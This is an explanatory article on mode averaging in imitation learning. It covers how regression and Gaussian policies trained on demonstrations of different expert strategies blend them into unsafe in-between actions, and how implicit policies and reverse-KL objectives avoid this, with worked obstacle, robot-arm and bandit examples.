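# Mode averaging in imitation learning: how blending expert strategies produces unsafe actions that no expert took

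## Demonstrations, policies and modes

Mode averaging is a failure of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying experts. It occurs when experts handled the same situation in different ways, each of them sound, and the trained system produces an action in between that no expert took. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a cup that some people pick up by the handle and others by the rim. A gripper aimed at the average of the two positions may grasp neither.

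### Policies and how they learn from experts

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. The observation might be a camera image together with the robot's joint angles, and the action might be a steering angle or a target position for a gripper. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to a single action, from stochastic ones, which define a probability distribution over actions. A robot with a stochastic policy samples its action from that distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can go differently. The distinction matters for mode averaging because the single action a deterministic policy outputs in each state can represent only one strategy.

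A *demonstration* is a recorded run of an expert doing the task: a series of observations, each with the action that the expert took next. *Behaviour cloning* cuts the recordings up into observation–action pairs and fits the policy to them by supervised learning, much as one would train a classifier on labelled photographs. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to action a on observation s. The standard objective is then to minimise

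L(θ) = − E[ log π_θ(a | s) ],

where the average E runs over all the pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations. In words: make the actions that experts took as probable as possible. The method needs no reward signal and no trial and error, which is much of its appeal. It also has no term for whether an action works. Resemblance to the record is all that the training measures.

A policy that outputs a single action has no probabilities to raise, so its designers train it by regression. They minimise the distance (usually squared) between its output and the expert's action. Such a *regression policy* is the simplest kind to build, and its loss pulls its output towards the average of the expert's actions.

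*Generative policies* sample their actions from a learned distribution. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe behaviour cloning and imitation learning as the main basis of today's large-scale robot control, and diffusion and flow matching as the two most popular ways to build a generative policy. Both techniques transform random noise into an action, and different noise can produce different actions. The output is often an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a routine in which the robot carries out the first part of a chunk, takes a new observation and generates another chunk.

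A stochastic policy may still be unable to represent two strategies. For example, a policy that outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) is stochastic, but the curve has only one peak. When the experts' actions fall into two separate groups, the best fit can place that peak between them.

### An obstacle with two ways round

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A fixed-width Gaussian policy cloned from these runs interpolates between the two and drives into the obstacle.

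In the same scene, a vehicle approaches an obstacle. Its action is a single number y, the sideways distance in metres from the obstacle's centre to the vehicle's path, negative to the left and positive to the right. Half the experts pass at y = −1.5 and half at y = +1.5. Any path within 1 m of the centre collides, so the collision zone runs from −1 to +1, and the *safe set*, the actions that do no harm, is everything outside it. The average of the two expert actions is 0, which takes the vehicle straight into the centre of the obstacle.

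The gap between the experts is 3 m wide, but only the middle 2 m is dangerous. A vehicle would get through the half-metre strip on each side, although no expert drove there. An *in-between action* (one in the gap, where there are no demonstrations) is therefore not necessarily unsafe, and how much of the gap is unsafe depends on the obstacle.

Engineers usually rescale actions before training. Dividing every distance by 1.5 m puts the experts at −1 and +1 and the collision zone between −2/3 and +2/3, without changing their relative positions.

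### What counts as a mode

Loose talk of "strategies" needs a test for when two actions belong to different ones. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, supply one. Take a single observation s and look at all the actions that experts took there. The behaviour is multimodal at s if these actions fall into finitely many sets C₁(s), …, C_K(s), with K at least two, and if every pair of sets lies some positive distance apart:

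supp p(· | s) ⊆ C₁(s) ∪ … ∪ C_K(s),

Δ(s) = min over k ≠ k′ of dist(C_k(s), C_k′(s)) > 0.

Here p(· | s) is the distribution of expert actions at s, and supp is its *support*, roughly the set of actions that have non-zero probability. Each set C_k(s) is one *mode*, and Δ(s) is the width of the narrowest gap. At the obstacle K is 2 and Δ is 3 m. Real drivers would not hit 1.5 m exactly, but if they spread between 1.4 m and 1.6 m on each side there would still be two modes, now 2.8 m apart. (Robotics papers also use "multimodal" for systems that combine vision, touch and language. That is an unrelated sense of the word.)

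The test applies to one observation at a time, so K can change during a run. There is one mode far from the obstacle, where every expert drives straight ahead, and there are two modes close to it. Once the vehicle has swung out to the left, its position determines the experts' next move, and there is one mode again. An ambiguity that causes a run to fail may last for only a short part of it.

The test is also purely geometric. Datres and colleagues describe each set as a valid strategy, but the formula does not test validity, so a cluster of shared mistakes would pass. The formula alone does not determine K either, because an analyst can always merge neighbouring sets.

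For policies that output chunks, the same definition applies to sequences of actions instead of single actions, and the length of the sequence matters. Two drivers about to take different routes may steer identically at first. Datres and colleagues saw something like this in recordings of a surgical robot grasping tissue, a task they designed to have two strategies. Their clustering method estimated an average of 1.47 modes when comparing the next 10 actions and 2.27 when comparing the next 30.

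### Why experts act differently in the same situation

Sometimes the expert has no preference between two options. For example, an expert driving around an obstacle in the middle of an open road has no reason to prefer one side, and over many runs will use both. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) includes a simulated task of this kind, with two blocks to push, each reached first in half the demonstrations. When the expert truly has no preference, a learner loses little by copying only one option. Ke and colleagues argue that this is true of many tasks.

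Experts also differ in style. For example, one person may grasp an object low down, while another may set things on a high spot. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) treats such habits as preferences that a user might want a robot to follow, and starts from the common case in which demonstrations of a new task aren't labeled with these preferences. Park and Levine suspect that this variety is part of what makes human data hard to reproduce with scripts, so their scripted demonstrators vary grasping angles, contact points, speeds and whole approaches to the task, and occasionally make mistakes and recover from them.

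Differences in skill are more harmful, because one of the clusters may consist of poor demonstrations. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) reports a test in a simulated kitchen where the demonstrations grasped an object from different sides and some of them were poor. One method, BED, grouped the good grasps from both sides as the same task and separated the poor runs. Other ways of representing the data separated the two good approaches from each other as well as from the poor runs. Clusters alone therefore do not show whether a group of demonstrations reflects a valid strategy or a recurring error.

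In other cases, the expert knew something that the learner cannot observe. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. The learner starts in the middle of a row of cells numbered from −N to N, with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end, but the learner observes only the cells within a small radius. The expert heads left from the start in half the episodes and right in the other half, and nothing in the learner's observation indicates which way the expert will go. After training with the usual loss for discrete actions, the learner moves left or right with probability 0.5 each at every step until it is close enough to an end to see whether the goal is there.

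Weihs and colleagues call this "policy averaging", which can be confusing. The learner averages the expert's action probabilities, so each step it takes is still either left or right. If the actions were velocities and the learner were trained by regression, it would average "left" and "right" and stand still.

Their second example, which has four doors, shows another consequence of hidden information. The first door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the learner would have to find by trial and error. One of the other three, chosen at random in each episode, gives 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. The expert knows which door gives 2 and goes straight to it, so every action in the demonstrations is right, but only for someone with that knowledge. A learner that reproduces the expert's frequencies opens one of the three at random and can expect −2/3. Settling on one mode, which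 is enough to get past the open-road obstacle, does not help here, because always opening the same one of the three also gives −2/3 on average.

An unstated goal or command is a special case of hidden information because someone could state it. *Behavior Transformers* uses demonstrations from the driving simulator CARLA in which half the runs turn left at an intersection and half turn right. Real drivers mostly choose a turn based on their destination. If the recording keeps the images and the steering but drops the destination, the same view of the intersection can be paired with either turn. Adding the instruction "turn left" to the observation leaves only one mode.

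*Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) divides the causes more coarsely, into the task itself (several goals in any order) and the demonstrators (different paths to one goal), and tries to measure their effect. It groups the expert states and actions into ten clusters each, then measures how consistently states in one cluster are paired with actions in one cluster. The ratio ranges from 0.1, for actions scattered at random, to 1. It was 0.184 for maze navigation and 0.604 for a robot picking task. The paper interprets the low figure as a sign of many paths to similar goals. That is plausible for a maze, but a low ratio need not mean separate modes, because ten clusters are coarse and two positions in the same cluster may simply require different moves.

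### Averaging, collapse and ordinary error

*Mode collapse* means reproducing some of the modes and dropping the rest. A policy that always passes the obstacle at −1.5 reproduces only half of what the experts did, but it never crashes. On the tissue-grasping task, Datres and colleagues found that a regression policy averaged the two strategies and succeeded in 0% of its attempts, while a policy that had collapsed onto a single mode succeeded in 85%. This is one proof-of-concept task, so it is little evidence of how often the gap is this large. Collapse can also remove useful alternatives. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions, and Datres and colleagues note that a policy that keeps only one of these has no other option when an obstacle or a joint limit rules it out.

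*Mode switching* is a fault that develops over time. The vehicle starts to the left, switches to the right, and reaches the obstacle without completing either manoeuvre, although each command may have matched an expert's. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can represent several strategies and still switch between them mid-run.

Ordinary prediction error is a deviation from an action that experts took. For example, the vehicle goes left but passes at −1.4 instead of −1.5 because there was too little data or the camera image was poor. More data and better fitting generally reduce such errors, but they do not reduce mode averaging in the same way, because a regression policy that outputs 0 at the obstacle may already have minimised its loss.

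Small errors can still add up, because a slip takes the robot to a state that demonstrators rarely visited, where another slip is more likely. Gao and colleagues treat this *distribution shift* as a separate problem from both poor fitting and the averaging of strategies. The causes can look alike to an observer, since a vehicle that was steered to pass on the left but drifted to −0.9 hits the obstacle, as does one steered toward the middle. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check the demonstrations to see whether the experts' actions lay on both sides of the policy's action at the moment when the run went wrong.

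## How a regression loss averages two correct actions

A short derivation shows why a regression policy trained on the obstacle runs steers at the centre of the obstacle.

### Squared error and the mean

Take a single observation s, and let A be the expert's action there, which varies from run to run. The policy has to output one number, c. Write m for the mean of A at this observation and split the error in two: c − A = (c − m) + (m − A). Squaring gives

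(c − A)² = (c − m)² + 2(c − m)(m − A) + (m − A)².

Now average over the expert's runs. The middle term vanishes, because c − m is a constant and m − A averages to zero. That leaves

E[(c − A)² | s] = (c − m)² + Var(A | s).

Changing c does not affect the variance of the expert's actions. It changes only (c − m)², which is zero when c = m and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore smallest when c is the mean of the expert's actions at that observation, called the *conditional mean*.

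At the obstacle, with the experts evenly split, the mean is 0 and the variance is 2.25 m², so an output of 0 has an expected loss of 2.25. An output of −1.5, which matches half the experts exactly, has an expected loss of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. Driving into the obstacle therefore has half the expected loss of driving round it.

The vehicle can still collide when the experts split unevenly. If 60% of them pass on the left, the mean is 0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.3, so the vehicle aims 0.3 m left of centre and collides. In general, if a share p of the experts goes left, the mean is 1.5(1 − 2p), which is past the left edge of the collision zone, at −1, only when p exceeds 5/6. At 90%, the vehicle passes safely at −1.2, but its clearance is 0.2 m, compared with 0.5 m for the experts.

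A policy's total loss is the average of its losses at each observation. If the network is flexible enough to set each output separately, the total is lowest when every output is the conditional mean. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived this for neural networks in the limit of unlimited data. The estimate of the mean is exact in that limit, so a larger dataset brings the vehicle closer to the centre of the obstacle. The minimum loss equals the variance of the expert's actions at each observation, averaged over all observations. A training loss that levels off well above zero can therefore be a symptom of averaging, though shaky demonstrations of a single strategy also keep the loss above zero.

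The derivation also applies to actions with several components, because the squared error is a sum over components and predicting the mean of each component minimizes it. For an action chunk, the result is the average of the demonstrated paths. Datres and colleagues tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policies received one image at the start and output the whole 60-step path. On all four tasks, the regression policy produced the average path and never succeeded.

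### The origin in robot arms

Researchers described the problem in the early 1990s, when they were training networks to control robot arms. Each set of joint angles puts the arm's hand in one position, which is easy to compute. Controlling the arm requires the inverse, finding joint angles that put the hand at a chosen position. Several sets of angles often work, so a network trained on examples of positions and angles receives different targets for the same input.

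Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, credits the general argument to a 1992 paper by Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the correct answers form a convex set, their mean is also correct and least squares causes no problem, but the mean of a non-convex set can fall outside it. Jordan and Rumelhart pointed out that this sets a lower limit on the error of any method that fits the inverse directly by least squares.

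The safe set at the obstacle is non-convex because it consists of two separate pieces. This separation makes averaging easy to spot, but averaging can also produce an unsafe action when the safe set is a single non-convex piece. Suppose people pick up a cup by the rim, at every point around it. Their grasp positions form an unbroken ring, which counts as a single mode under the test that Datres and colleagues proposed, but the mean is in the middle of the opening, where there is nothing to hold.

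Bishop's robot arm has two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2, and moves in a plane. Within the joint limits he chose, the arm can reach part of its workspace in two ways, with the elbow up or with the elbow down. The two elbow angles are mirror images about the straight position, so their average is always a straight arm. For example, the arm can reach a target 0.917 from the base with the elbow joint at 120° or 240°. The average, 180°, extends the arm to its full length of 1.0, so the hand overshoots by about 0.083. This is a mild case because the hand still goes in the right direction.

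Bishop trained a network by least squares on 1,000 random arm positions and tested it on another 1,000. Where two solutions existed, the network placed the hand on the outer boundary of the workspace, as the geometry predicts. Its root-mean-square (RMS) error was 0.0578, compared with 0.0053 for a network that output a mixture of two Gaussians instead of a single answer. The least-squares network also made sizeable, though smaller, errors where only one solution existed. Bishop attributed a similar effect in a simpler problem to the network having to make one global fit to all the data. A policy could likewise get worse in situations where every expert agreed.

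That simpler problem also rules out noisy data as the cause. Bishop generated 1,000 points from a wavy curve, x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt), with a little noise. A network with 5 hidden units predicted x from t very well. He then swapped the input and the output, so that some values of x had three valid values of t. The best network he obtained after careful optimisation had 20 hidden units, and it fitted the same points poorly.

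Ghahramani tested an ordinary least-squares network on an arm with three joints and a total length of 2.5, and it missed the target by 1.211 (RMS). He then fitted a mixture of 60 Gaussians to the joint distribution of positions and angles, and used that model to choose answers in different ways. Taking the conditional mean gave an error of 1.128, hardly better than the network. Sampling from the conditional distribution gave 0.247, and using only the most probable Gaussian gave 0.134. The fitted model therefore contained the separate solutions, and the error came from averaging them.

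Ghahramani's other examples have different causes. In a model of the vocal tract, symmetry allows different tongue positions to produce the same vowel. In a room with two objects, the learner receives light-sensor readings that depend on both objects but is told the position of only one. He notes that regression on these data would always predict a single object midway between the two. The room example resembles imitating an expert who knew something the learner cannot observe.

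Jordan and Rumelhart addressed this by training a model of the arm that predicts the hand's position from the joint angles, then using it to convert errors in the hand's position into corrections to the angles. Either elbow position then has zero error, while their average does not. This approach requires knowing where the hand should end up. Behaviour cloning has only the expert's action to compare against, so it still measures error in the actions themselves, which leads to averaging.

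### A Gaussian output

A designer might hope to escape by letting the policy output a distribution. The simplest choice is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, trained by maximum likelihood. Its loss on an expert action a is

−log π(a | s) = (a − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant.

If the designer fixes σ, only the squared-error term of the loss depends on μ, and the best μ is again the conditional mean. Training a Gaussian with fixed σ is therefore the same as training with squared error, up to a scale factor.

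If the network learns σ as well, the best μ is still the mean, and the best σ² is the variance of the expert's actions. At the obstacle that means μ = 0 and σ = 1.5 m. This σ matches the spread of the experts' actions, but the Gaussian has only one peak, and it is still at the centre of the obstacle. The edges of the collision zone lie two thirds of a standard deviation from the centre, so 49.5% of the policy's samples fall inside it. Another 29% pass more than 1.6 m from the centre, wider than any expert drove. About 6% come within 10 cm of a path that an expert took.

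The curve is wide because maximum likelihood training is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that penalises giving low probability to actions experts take. The curve therefore widens until it gives both sides a reasonable probability. With a 60/40 split, the mean moves only to −0.3 m and the standard deviation shrinks only to 1.47 m, so about half the samples still collide.

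Some policies learn one σ for all observations, which can be worse. The best shared σ² is the average of the variances across observations. Suppose the choice of side arises in one observation out of ten and the experts agree exactly in the rest. Then σ is about 0.47 m, and 96.5% of the samples at the obstacle collide. Bishop tested the more flexible version, in which the width varies with the input, on his wavy curve and found that it still represented the data poorly wherever there were several answers.

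### Absolute error and the median

Replacing the squared error with the absolute error |c − A| removes the mean from the calculation. Moving c slightly to the right increases its distance from every expert action on its left and reduces its distance from every action on its right. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

P(A < c) − P(A > c).

The loss is lowest where the two probabilities balance, which is at the median.

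With 60% of the experts on the left, the slope anywhere between the modes is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The loss therefore falls as c moves left, until c reaches the majority's action at −1.5. The expected loss there is 1.2 m, compared with 1.5 m at the centre of the obstacle. Minimising absolute error therefore steers the vehicle safely past on the majority side, while minimising squared error on the same data causes a crash.

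At 50/50 the slope is zero across the whole gap, so every output from −1.5 to +1.5 m has the same expected loss of 1.5 m, and the loss does not favour an expert's action over the centre of the obstacle. The output then depends on where training started and on what the network learned from neighbouring observations. Exact ties are rare in real data, but a 51/49 split gives a slope of only 0.02. The majority can also change sides from one observation to the next, which makes the median jump 3 m.

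The Huber loss, which many programmers use as a compromise, brings the averaging back. It squares errors up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 1 m and a 60/40 split, the loss is lowest at −0.83 m, inside the collision zone. At 50/50, every output between −0.5 and +0.5 m minimizes the loss, and all of them cause a collision. Unlike with squared or absolute error, the result also depends on the units. If an engineer first divides the actions by 1.5 and keeps the threshold at 1, the 60/40 output moves to −0.5 m.

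The median offers less protection when actions have several dimensions. The usual absolute loss adds up the errors in each coordinate, so its minimiser takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose that three experts take the actions (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The coordinate medians give (0, 1), which no expert chose, although each coordinate matches one expert's action. The total absolute error is 4 at this point and at least 5 at any of the three expert actions. Minimising the total straight-line distance in this example also gives a point inside the triangle formed by the three actions, so it doesn't match any expert's action either. An action chunk has many coordinates, so a policy trained on chunks with absolute error can combine pieces of different demonstrations into one path.

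### A consistent expert and a continuous policy

A policy can also produce an in-between action when experts never disagree at the same observation. Suppose the vehicle starts anywhere from 2 m left of the obstacle's centre line to 2 m right of it, and the expert always passes at −1.5 from a start on the left and at +1.5 from a start on the right. The start determines the action, so every observation has one mode and there is no variance for a regression loss to average over.

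The expert's rule jumps from one value to another, but a standard neural network is a continuous function of its input, so the policy cannot reproduce the jump. If the policy outputs −1.5 at one start and +1.5 at another, then by the intermediate value theorem it outputs every value in between, including 0, at some start between them. From the start where it outputs 0, the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle.

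The policy is unsafe only in a narrow band of starting positions. If the nearest demonstrations began 10 cm either side of the centre line and the network interpolates linearly between them, its output lies in the collision zone for starts within 6.7 cm of the centre. This band is 13 cm wide and contains one start in thirty if all starts are equally likely. The policy reproduces every demonstration exactly, so its training loss is zero. The chance that thirty test runs from random starts would all miss the fault is more than a third.

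Extra data affects this case differently from disagreement. When demonstrations start 1 cm from the centre line, the band shrinks to 1.3 cm, but no finite amount of data eliminates it while the policy stays continuous. Switching from squared to absolute error makes no difference because both losses are already zero. Adding information about the expert's intention to the policy's input doesn't help either, because the starting position already determines which way the expert will go.

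The theorem guarantees a collision only because the action here is a single number. If the policy also controlled speed, a continuous policy could avoid the obstacle by slowing to a stop for starts near the centre line, where its steering crosses from one side to the other. But an imitation loss would not train the policy to stop if the experts never did.

### Implicit policies

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch et al., 2021) demonstrated the effect on one-dimensional functions with a jump. Networks trained with squared error passed through every intermediate value between the training samples on either side of the jump. A second kind of model, built on an almost identical network, reproduced the jump sharply.

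That second kind is an *implicit* policy. The network does not output an action. It takes an observation o and a candidate action a, and outputs one number, the energy E(o, a). The policy then searches for the candidate with the lowest energy and carries it out:

â = argmin over a of E(o, a).

At the obstacle, the energy plotted against the sideways distance y can have one valley at −1.5 and another at +1.5. As the starting position moves from left to right, the left valley becomes shallower and the right one deeper. The energy changes smoothly, but the chosen action, which is the y with the lowest energy, jumps from −1.5 to +1.5 when the two valleys are equally deep, without passing through the values between them.

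To train the network, Florence and colleagues paired each expert action a with a set of counter-examples ã₁, …, ã_N, which are other actions within the allowed range. The loss is

−log [ e^(−E(o, a)) / ( e^(−E(o, a)) + Σ_j e^(−E(o, ã_j)) ) ].

Minimising this loss lowers the energy of the expert's action and raises the energy of the counter-examples. Some counter-examples will lie near the middle of the obstacle, where the energy stays high because there are no expert actions to lower it. The same training therefore also works when experts disagree at one observation, since two different actions can have equally low energy, whereas under squared error the best prediction is their midpoint.

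Two theorems support the approach. The first is that for any rule that assigns a set of actions to each observation, a continuous energy function exists whose minimisers are exactly those actions, provided that the rule's graph is closed (it includes its own boundary points). The proof uses the distance to the graph as the energy. The second is that a network which approximates such an energy well enough selects a point arbitrarily close to the graph. The selected action can therefore be one that is right for a slightly different observation. For example, a vehicle starting 1 cm right of centre might pass on the left, which does no harm here. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find a suitable energy function.

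Florence and colleagues isolated the effect of jumps in a simulated task where a scripted expert steered a particle towards one goal and, once it was near, switched to a second. Only one action was correct at any time. With 2,000 demonstrations in each case, the implicit policy reached 95% success in spaces of up to 16 dimensions, while the regression policy did so only up to 8. Regression therefore handled the jump well in the easier versions, which is consistent with the jump affecting only a narrow band of states that many runs never enter.

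The differences were larger on a real robot arm that pushed blocks, guided by camera images, with 60 trials per method on each task. On inserting a block into a fixture with 1 mm of tolerance, the implicit policy scored 83.3% and the regression policy 6.7%. Florence and colleagues attributed this to the abrupt changes of action needed to nudge the block far enough but not too far. On a task where demonstrators pushed two blocks into either of two fixtures in either order, the implicit policy scored 88.3% and the regression policy 55.0%. On a similar task with a fixed order, they scored 85.0% and 35.0%. The gap was wider where the demonstrators had less freedom, which would be odd if disagreement between demonstrations were the main cause. However, the fixed-order task had only 95 demonstrations, compared with 410 for the other task, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

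Better handling of images may also explain part of the advantage. Florence and colleagues trained both kinds of model to locate a green dot in a picture, a task with one right answer and no jumps. With little data, the implicit model's test error was 10 to 100 times lower. In a simulated kitchen, the implicit policy scored 3.37 to regression's 1.76 on one set of demonstrations, but lower than regression on the other two. It also needs more computation, both in training and each time it chooses an action, because it searches over candidates, whereas a regression policy computes its output once.

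## Which measure of mismatch covers both modes and which picks one

Behaviour cloning scores a policy by how probable it makes the experts' actions. Giving probability to an action no expert took lowers the score only indirectly, by taking probability away from the actions experts did take. A Gaussian trained by maximum likelihood can therefore spread across the whole obstacle with little loss in score. Ke and colleagues trace mode averaging to this imbalance. They argue that training should directly penalise actions no expert took, even if the policy then reproduces only one of the experts' strategies.

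### A family of divergences

A *divergence* is a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Ke and colleagues work with *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions one action at a time. Write p(x) for the probability that the expert takes action x, and q(x) for the probability that the policy takes it. Then

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) f( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all actions and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the policy matches the expert exactly, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Different choices of f give different divergences:

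- *Forward KL*, from f(u) = u log u, is Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).
- *Reverse KL*, from f(u) = −log u, is Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ).
- *Jensen-Shannon* compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2. It is ½ Σ p(x) log( p(x) / m(x) ) + ½ Σ q(x) log( q(x) / m(x) ).
- *Total variation*, from f(u) = ½|u − 1|, is ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Forward KL weights each action by how often the expert takes it. An action the expert never takes has zero weight, so it adds nothing to forward KL however often the policy takes it. Forward KL is infinite if the policy never takes an action that the expert sometimes takes, which is why researchers call it *mode-covering*.

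Reverse KL weights each action by how often the policy takes it. Ignoring a mode raises the divergence only modestly, but putting any probability outside the expert's support makes it infinite. This behavior is usually called *mode-seeking*. Jensen-Shannon is never infinite, because the average of the two distributions, m, is positive wherever either one is. With natural logarithms, it cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69.

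### The divergences behind three existing methods

Ke and colleagues apply these measures to whole runs and show that three well-known methods fit the scheme. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the world responds. The world responds in the same way to the expert and the learner, so its part cancels in the ratio p/q. For forward KL, that leaves the average of

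log π*(a | s) − log π(a | s)

over the expert's own observations and actions, where π* is the expert's policy and π the learner's. The learner cannot change the first term. Minimising the rest is behaviour cloning.

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the learner's network against a second network, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell the expert's observation–action pairs from the learner's. The learner uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert's. Apart from an extra term that encourages randomness, this procedure minimises an estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

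In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner controls the vehicle while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner then retrains on all the labels collected so far. Ke and colleagues show that this minimises an upper bound on total variation. For runs of T steps,

total variation between runs ≤ T √( E[ KL( π*(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ) ] ),

where the average E is over the situations that the learner itself reaches.

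The divergence inside the square root is forward KL, so DAgger can average modes at any single observation, as behaviour cloning does. DAgger addresses distribution shift, which is a different problem. Ke and colleagues also describe a learner that immediately leaves a race track and then imitates the expert perfectly wherever it goes next. Its DAgger loss there is zero, although the expert never left the track.

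### When the choice matters

All four divergences in the list are zero when the policy equals the expert's and positive otherwise. So if the *policy class* (the policies a given type of model can represent) includes the expert's policy, and training finds the optimum, all four lead to the same result. A policy with two peaks, trained by forward KL on unlimited data, would put one peak on each side of the obstacle and nothing in the middle.

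The choice of divergence matters when no policy in the class matches the expert, as with a single Gaussian at the obstacle. Training then always leaves some mismatch, and the divergence determines which kind. Ke and colleagues therefore treat this choice as a question of how to fail safely.

### The three-action bandit

Their smallest example is a *bandit*, a problem with one situation and one decision. The expert plays actions a and b half the time each and never plays a third action, c. The learner chooses among three policies. One always plays a, one always plays b, and the third, M, plays a, b and c with probabilities e, e and 1 − 2e. M stands for the averaging policy because it covers both of the expert's actions but also plays c.

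At e = 0.25, M plays c half the time. The divergences are then as follows, with "always b" scoring the same as "always a":

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.69 | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.69 | infinite | 0.216 | 0.5 |

Forward KL is infinite for "always a" because the policy never plays b, which gives the term 0.5 log(0.5/0). For M, forward KL is log(0.5/0.25) = log 2, or 0.69. Reverse KL is log(1/0.5), also 0.69, for "always a". It is infinite for M because M plays c half the time and the experts never do, which gives the term 0.5 log(0.5/0).

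Jensen-Shannon takes one more step. The average of the expert and "always a" is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The KL divergence from the expert to this average is 0.144 and from the policy to it 0.288, and the mean of the two is 0.216. For M the average is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), and the same two numbers appear in the opposite order. (The formula that Ke and colleagues use gives double these values, which does not affect the ranking.)

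Changing e breaks the tie. At e = 0.2, Jensen-Shannon is 0.274 for M and still 0.216 for "always a", so the single-mode policy has the lower divergence. Ke and colleagues ran their main experiment at e = 0.28, where M wins with 0.184 although it plays c 44% of the time. Their finding that Jensen-Shannon interpolates in the bandit therefore depends on setting e just above the value where the two policies tie. They also plot the divergences over a range of e and describe Jensen-Shannon as lying between the other two.

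For any e above zero, forward KL is lower for M than for a policy that plays only one of the expert's actions. At e = 0.01, M plays c 98% of the time, but its forward KL is only 3.9, while the single-action policy's is infinite. Reverse KL is just as extreme in the opposite direction. It is infinite for M even at e = 0.495, where M copies the expert almost perfectly and plays c only 1% of the time.

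The infinities disappear if the expert occasionally plays c by mistake. Suppose this happens once in a thousand times, and the expert splits the rest evenly between a and b. A version of M that plays c 10% of the time then has a reverse KL of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for "always a". Of these two policies, minimising reverse KL would select M, which plays c a hundred times as often as the expert. Reverse KL's tendency to pick one mode therefore depends on how rarely the expert acts in the gap between modes.

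### A Gaussian at the obstacle

In the vehicle example, suppose the experts vary around each route with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the policy is a Gaussian whose width the network can learn. Forward KL is again lowest for the wide curve centred on the obstacle, while reverse KL is lowest for a narrow curve on one of the two routes. A policy with that narrow curve matches half the experts and almost never collides.

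A fixed width weakens this protection. If the designer sets the policy's standard deviation to 0.5 m, minimising reverse KL puts the peak almost exactly on one of the routes, but 16% of samples still hit the obstacle, compared with 95% under forward KL. Above a fixed width of about 1.2 m, reverse KL also has its minimum at the centre, because a curve that wide would extend far beyond either route if it were centred there. The racing example that Ke and colleagues use to motivate reverse KL has a fixed-width Gaussian, so reverse KL avoids averaging there only if the width is small compared with the gap.

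With an uneven split, the cost of choosing each mode has a simple form. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, derives it for a policy confined to one of several non-overlapping modes. If mode j has a share w_j of the demonstrations, then

reverse KL = (reverse KL to mode j alone) − log w_j.

When 60% of the experts go left, a perfect copy of the left route has a divergence of −log 0.6 = 0.51, and a perfect copy of the right route has a divergence of 0.92. The left route therefore gives the lower divergence unless the policy fits it worse than the right route by more than 0.41. Training may not find the lower value, because once a narrow Gaussian sits on the right route, every small shift to the left increases the divergence. Ke and colleagues likewise expect the chosen side to depend on where training starts as well as on the mix of demonstrations.

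### What the experiments tested

Besides the bandit, Ke and colleagues used a three-by-three grid with a start, a goal and an undesirable centre cell. The expert's demonstrations took different routes around the centre. The learner chose one of four directions in each cell, with some random noise in its control and movements. The grid is small enough that Ke and colleagues could enumerate every policy and calculate each divergence exactly. The policy with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes. The best policies under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon went between the routes, a behaviour Ke and colleagues class as unsafe.

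Enumeration is impossible for larger problems, so they also trained policies on both tasks by *policy gradient*, which adjusts a policy in small steps according to the results of its own runs. Again, only the version based on reverse KL settled on a single expert strategy.

Ke and colleagues then tested simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or reach in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These tests provide little evidence about averaging, because the experts were trained policies with a single mode. Reverse KL and GAIL performed similarly on three of the bodies, and reverse KL scored higher on the other three. Training was slow and tended to get stuck, so they gave the learner a share of the task's true reward, with a weight of 0.2, which meant it was no longer learning from demonstrations alone. The evidence that reverse KL avoids averaging therefore comes from one problem with three actions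 and another with nine cells.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) examines whether the direction of KL explains why adversarial methods outperform behaviour cloning. It compares AIRL, an adversarial method that minimises reverse KL, with FAIRL, a version introduced in the paper that minimises forward KL. Both match the situations the expert reaches as well as the expert's actions.

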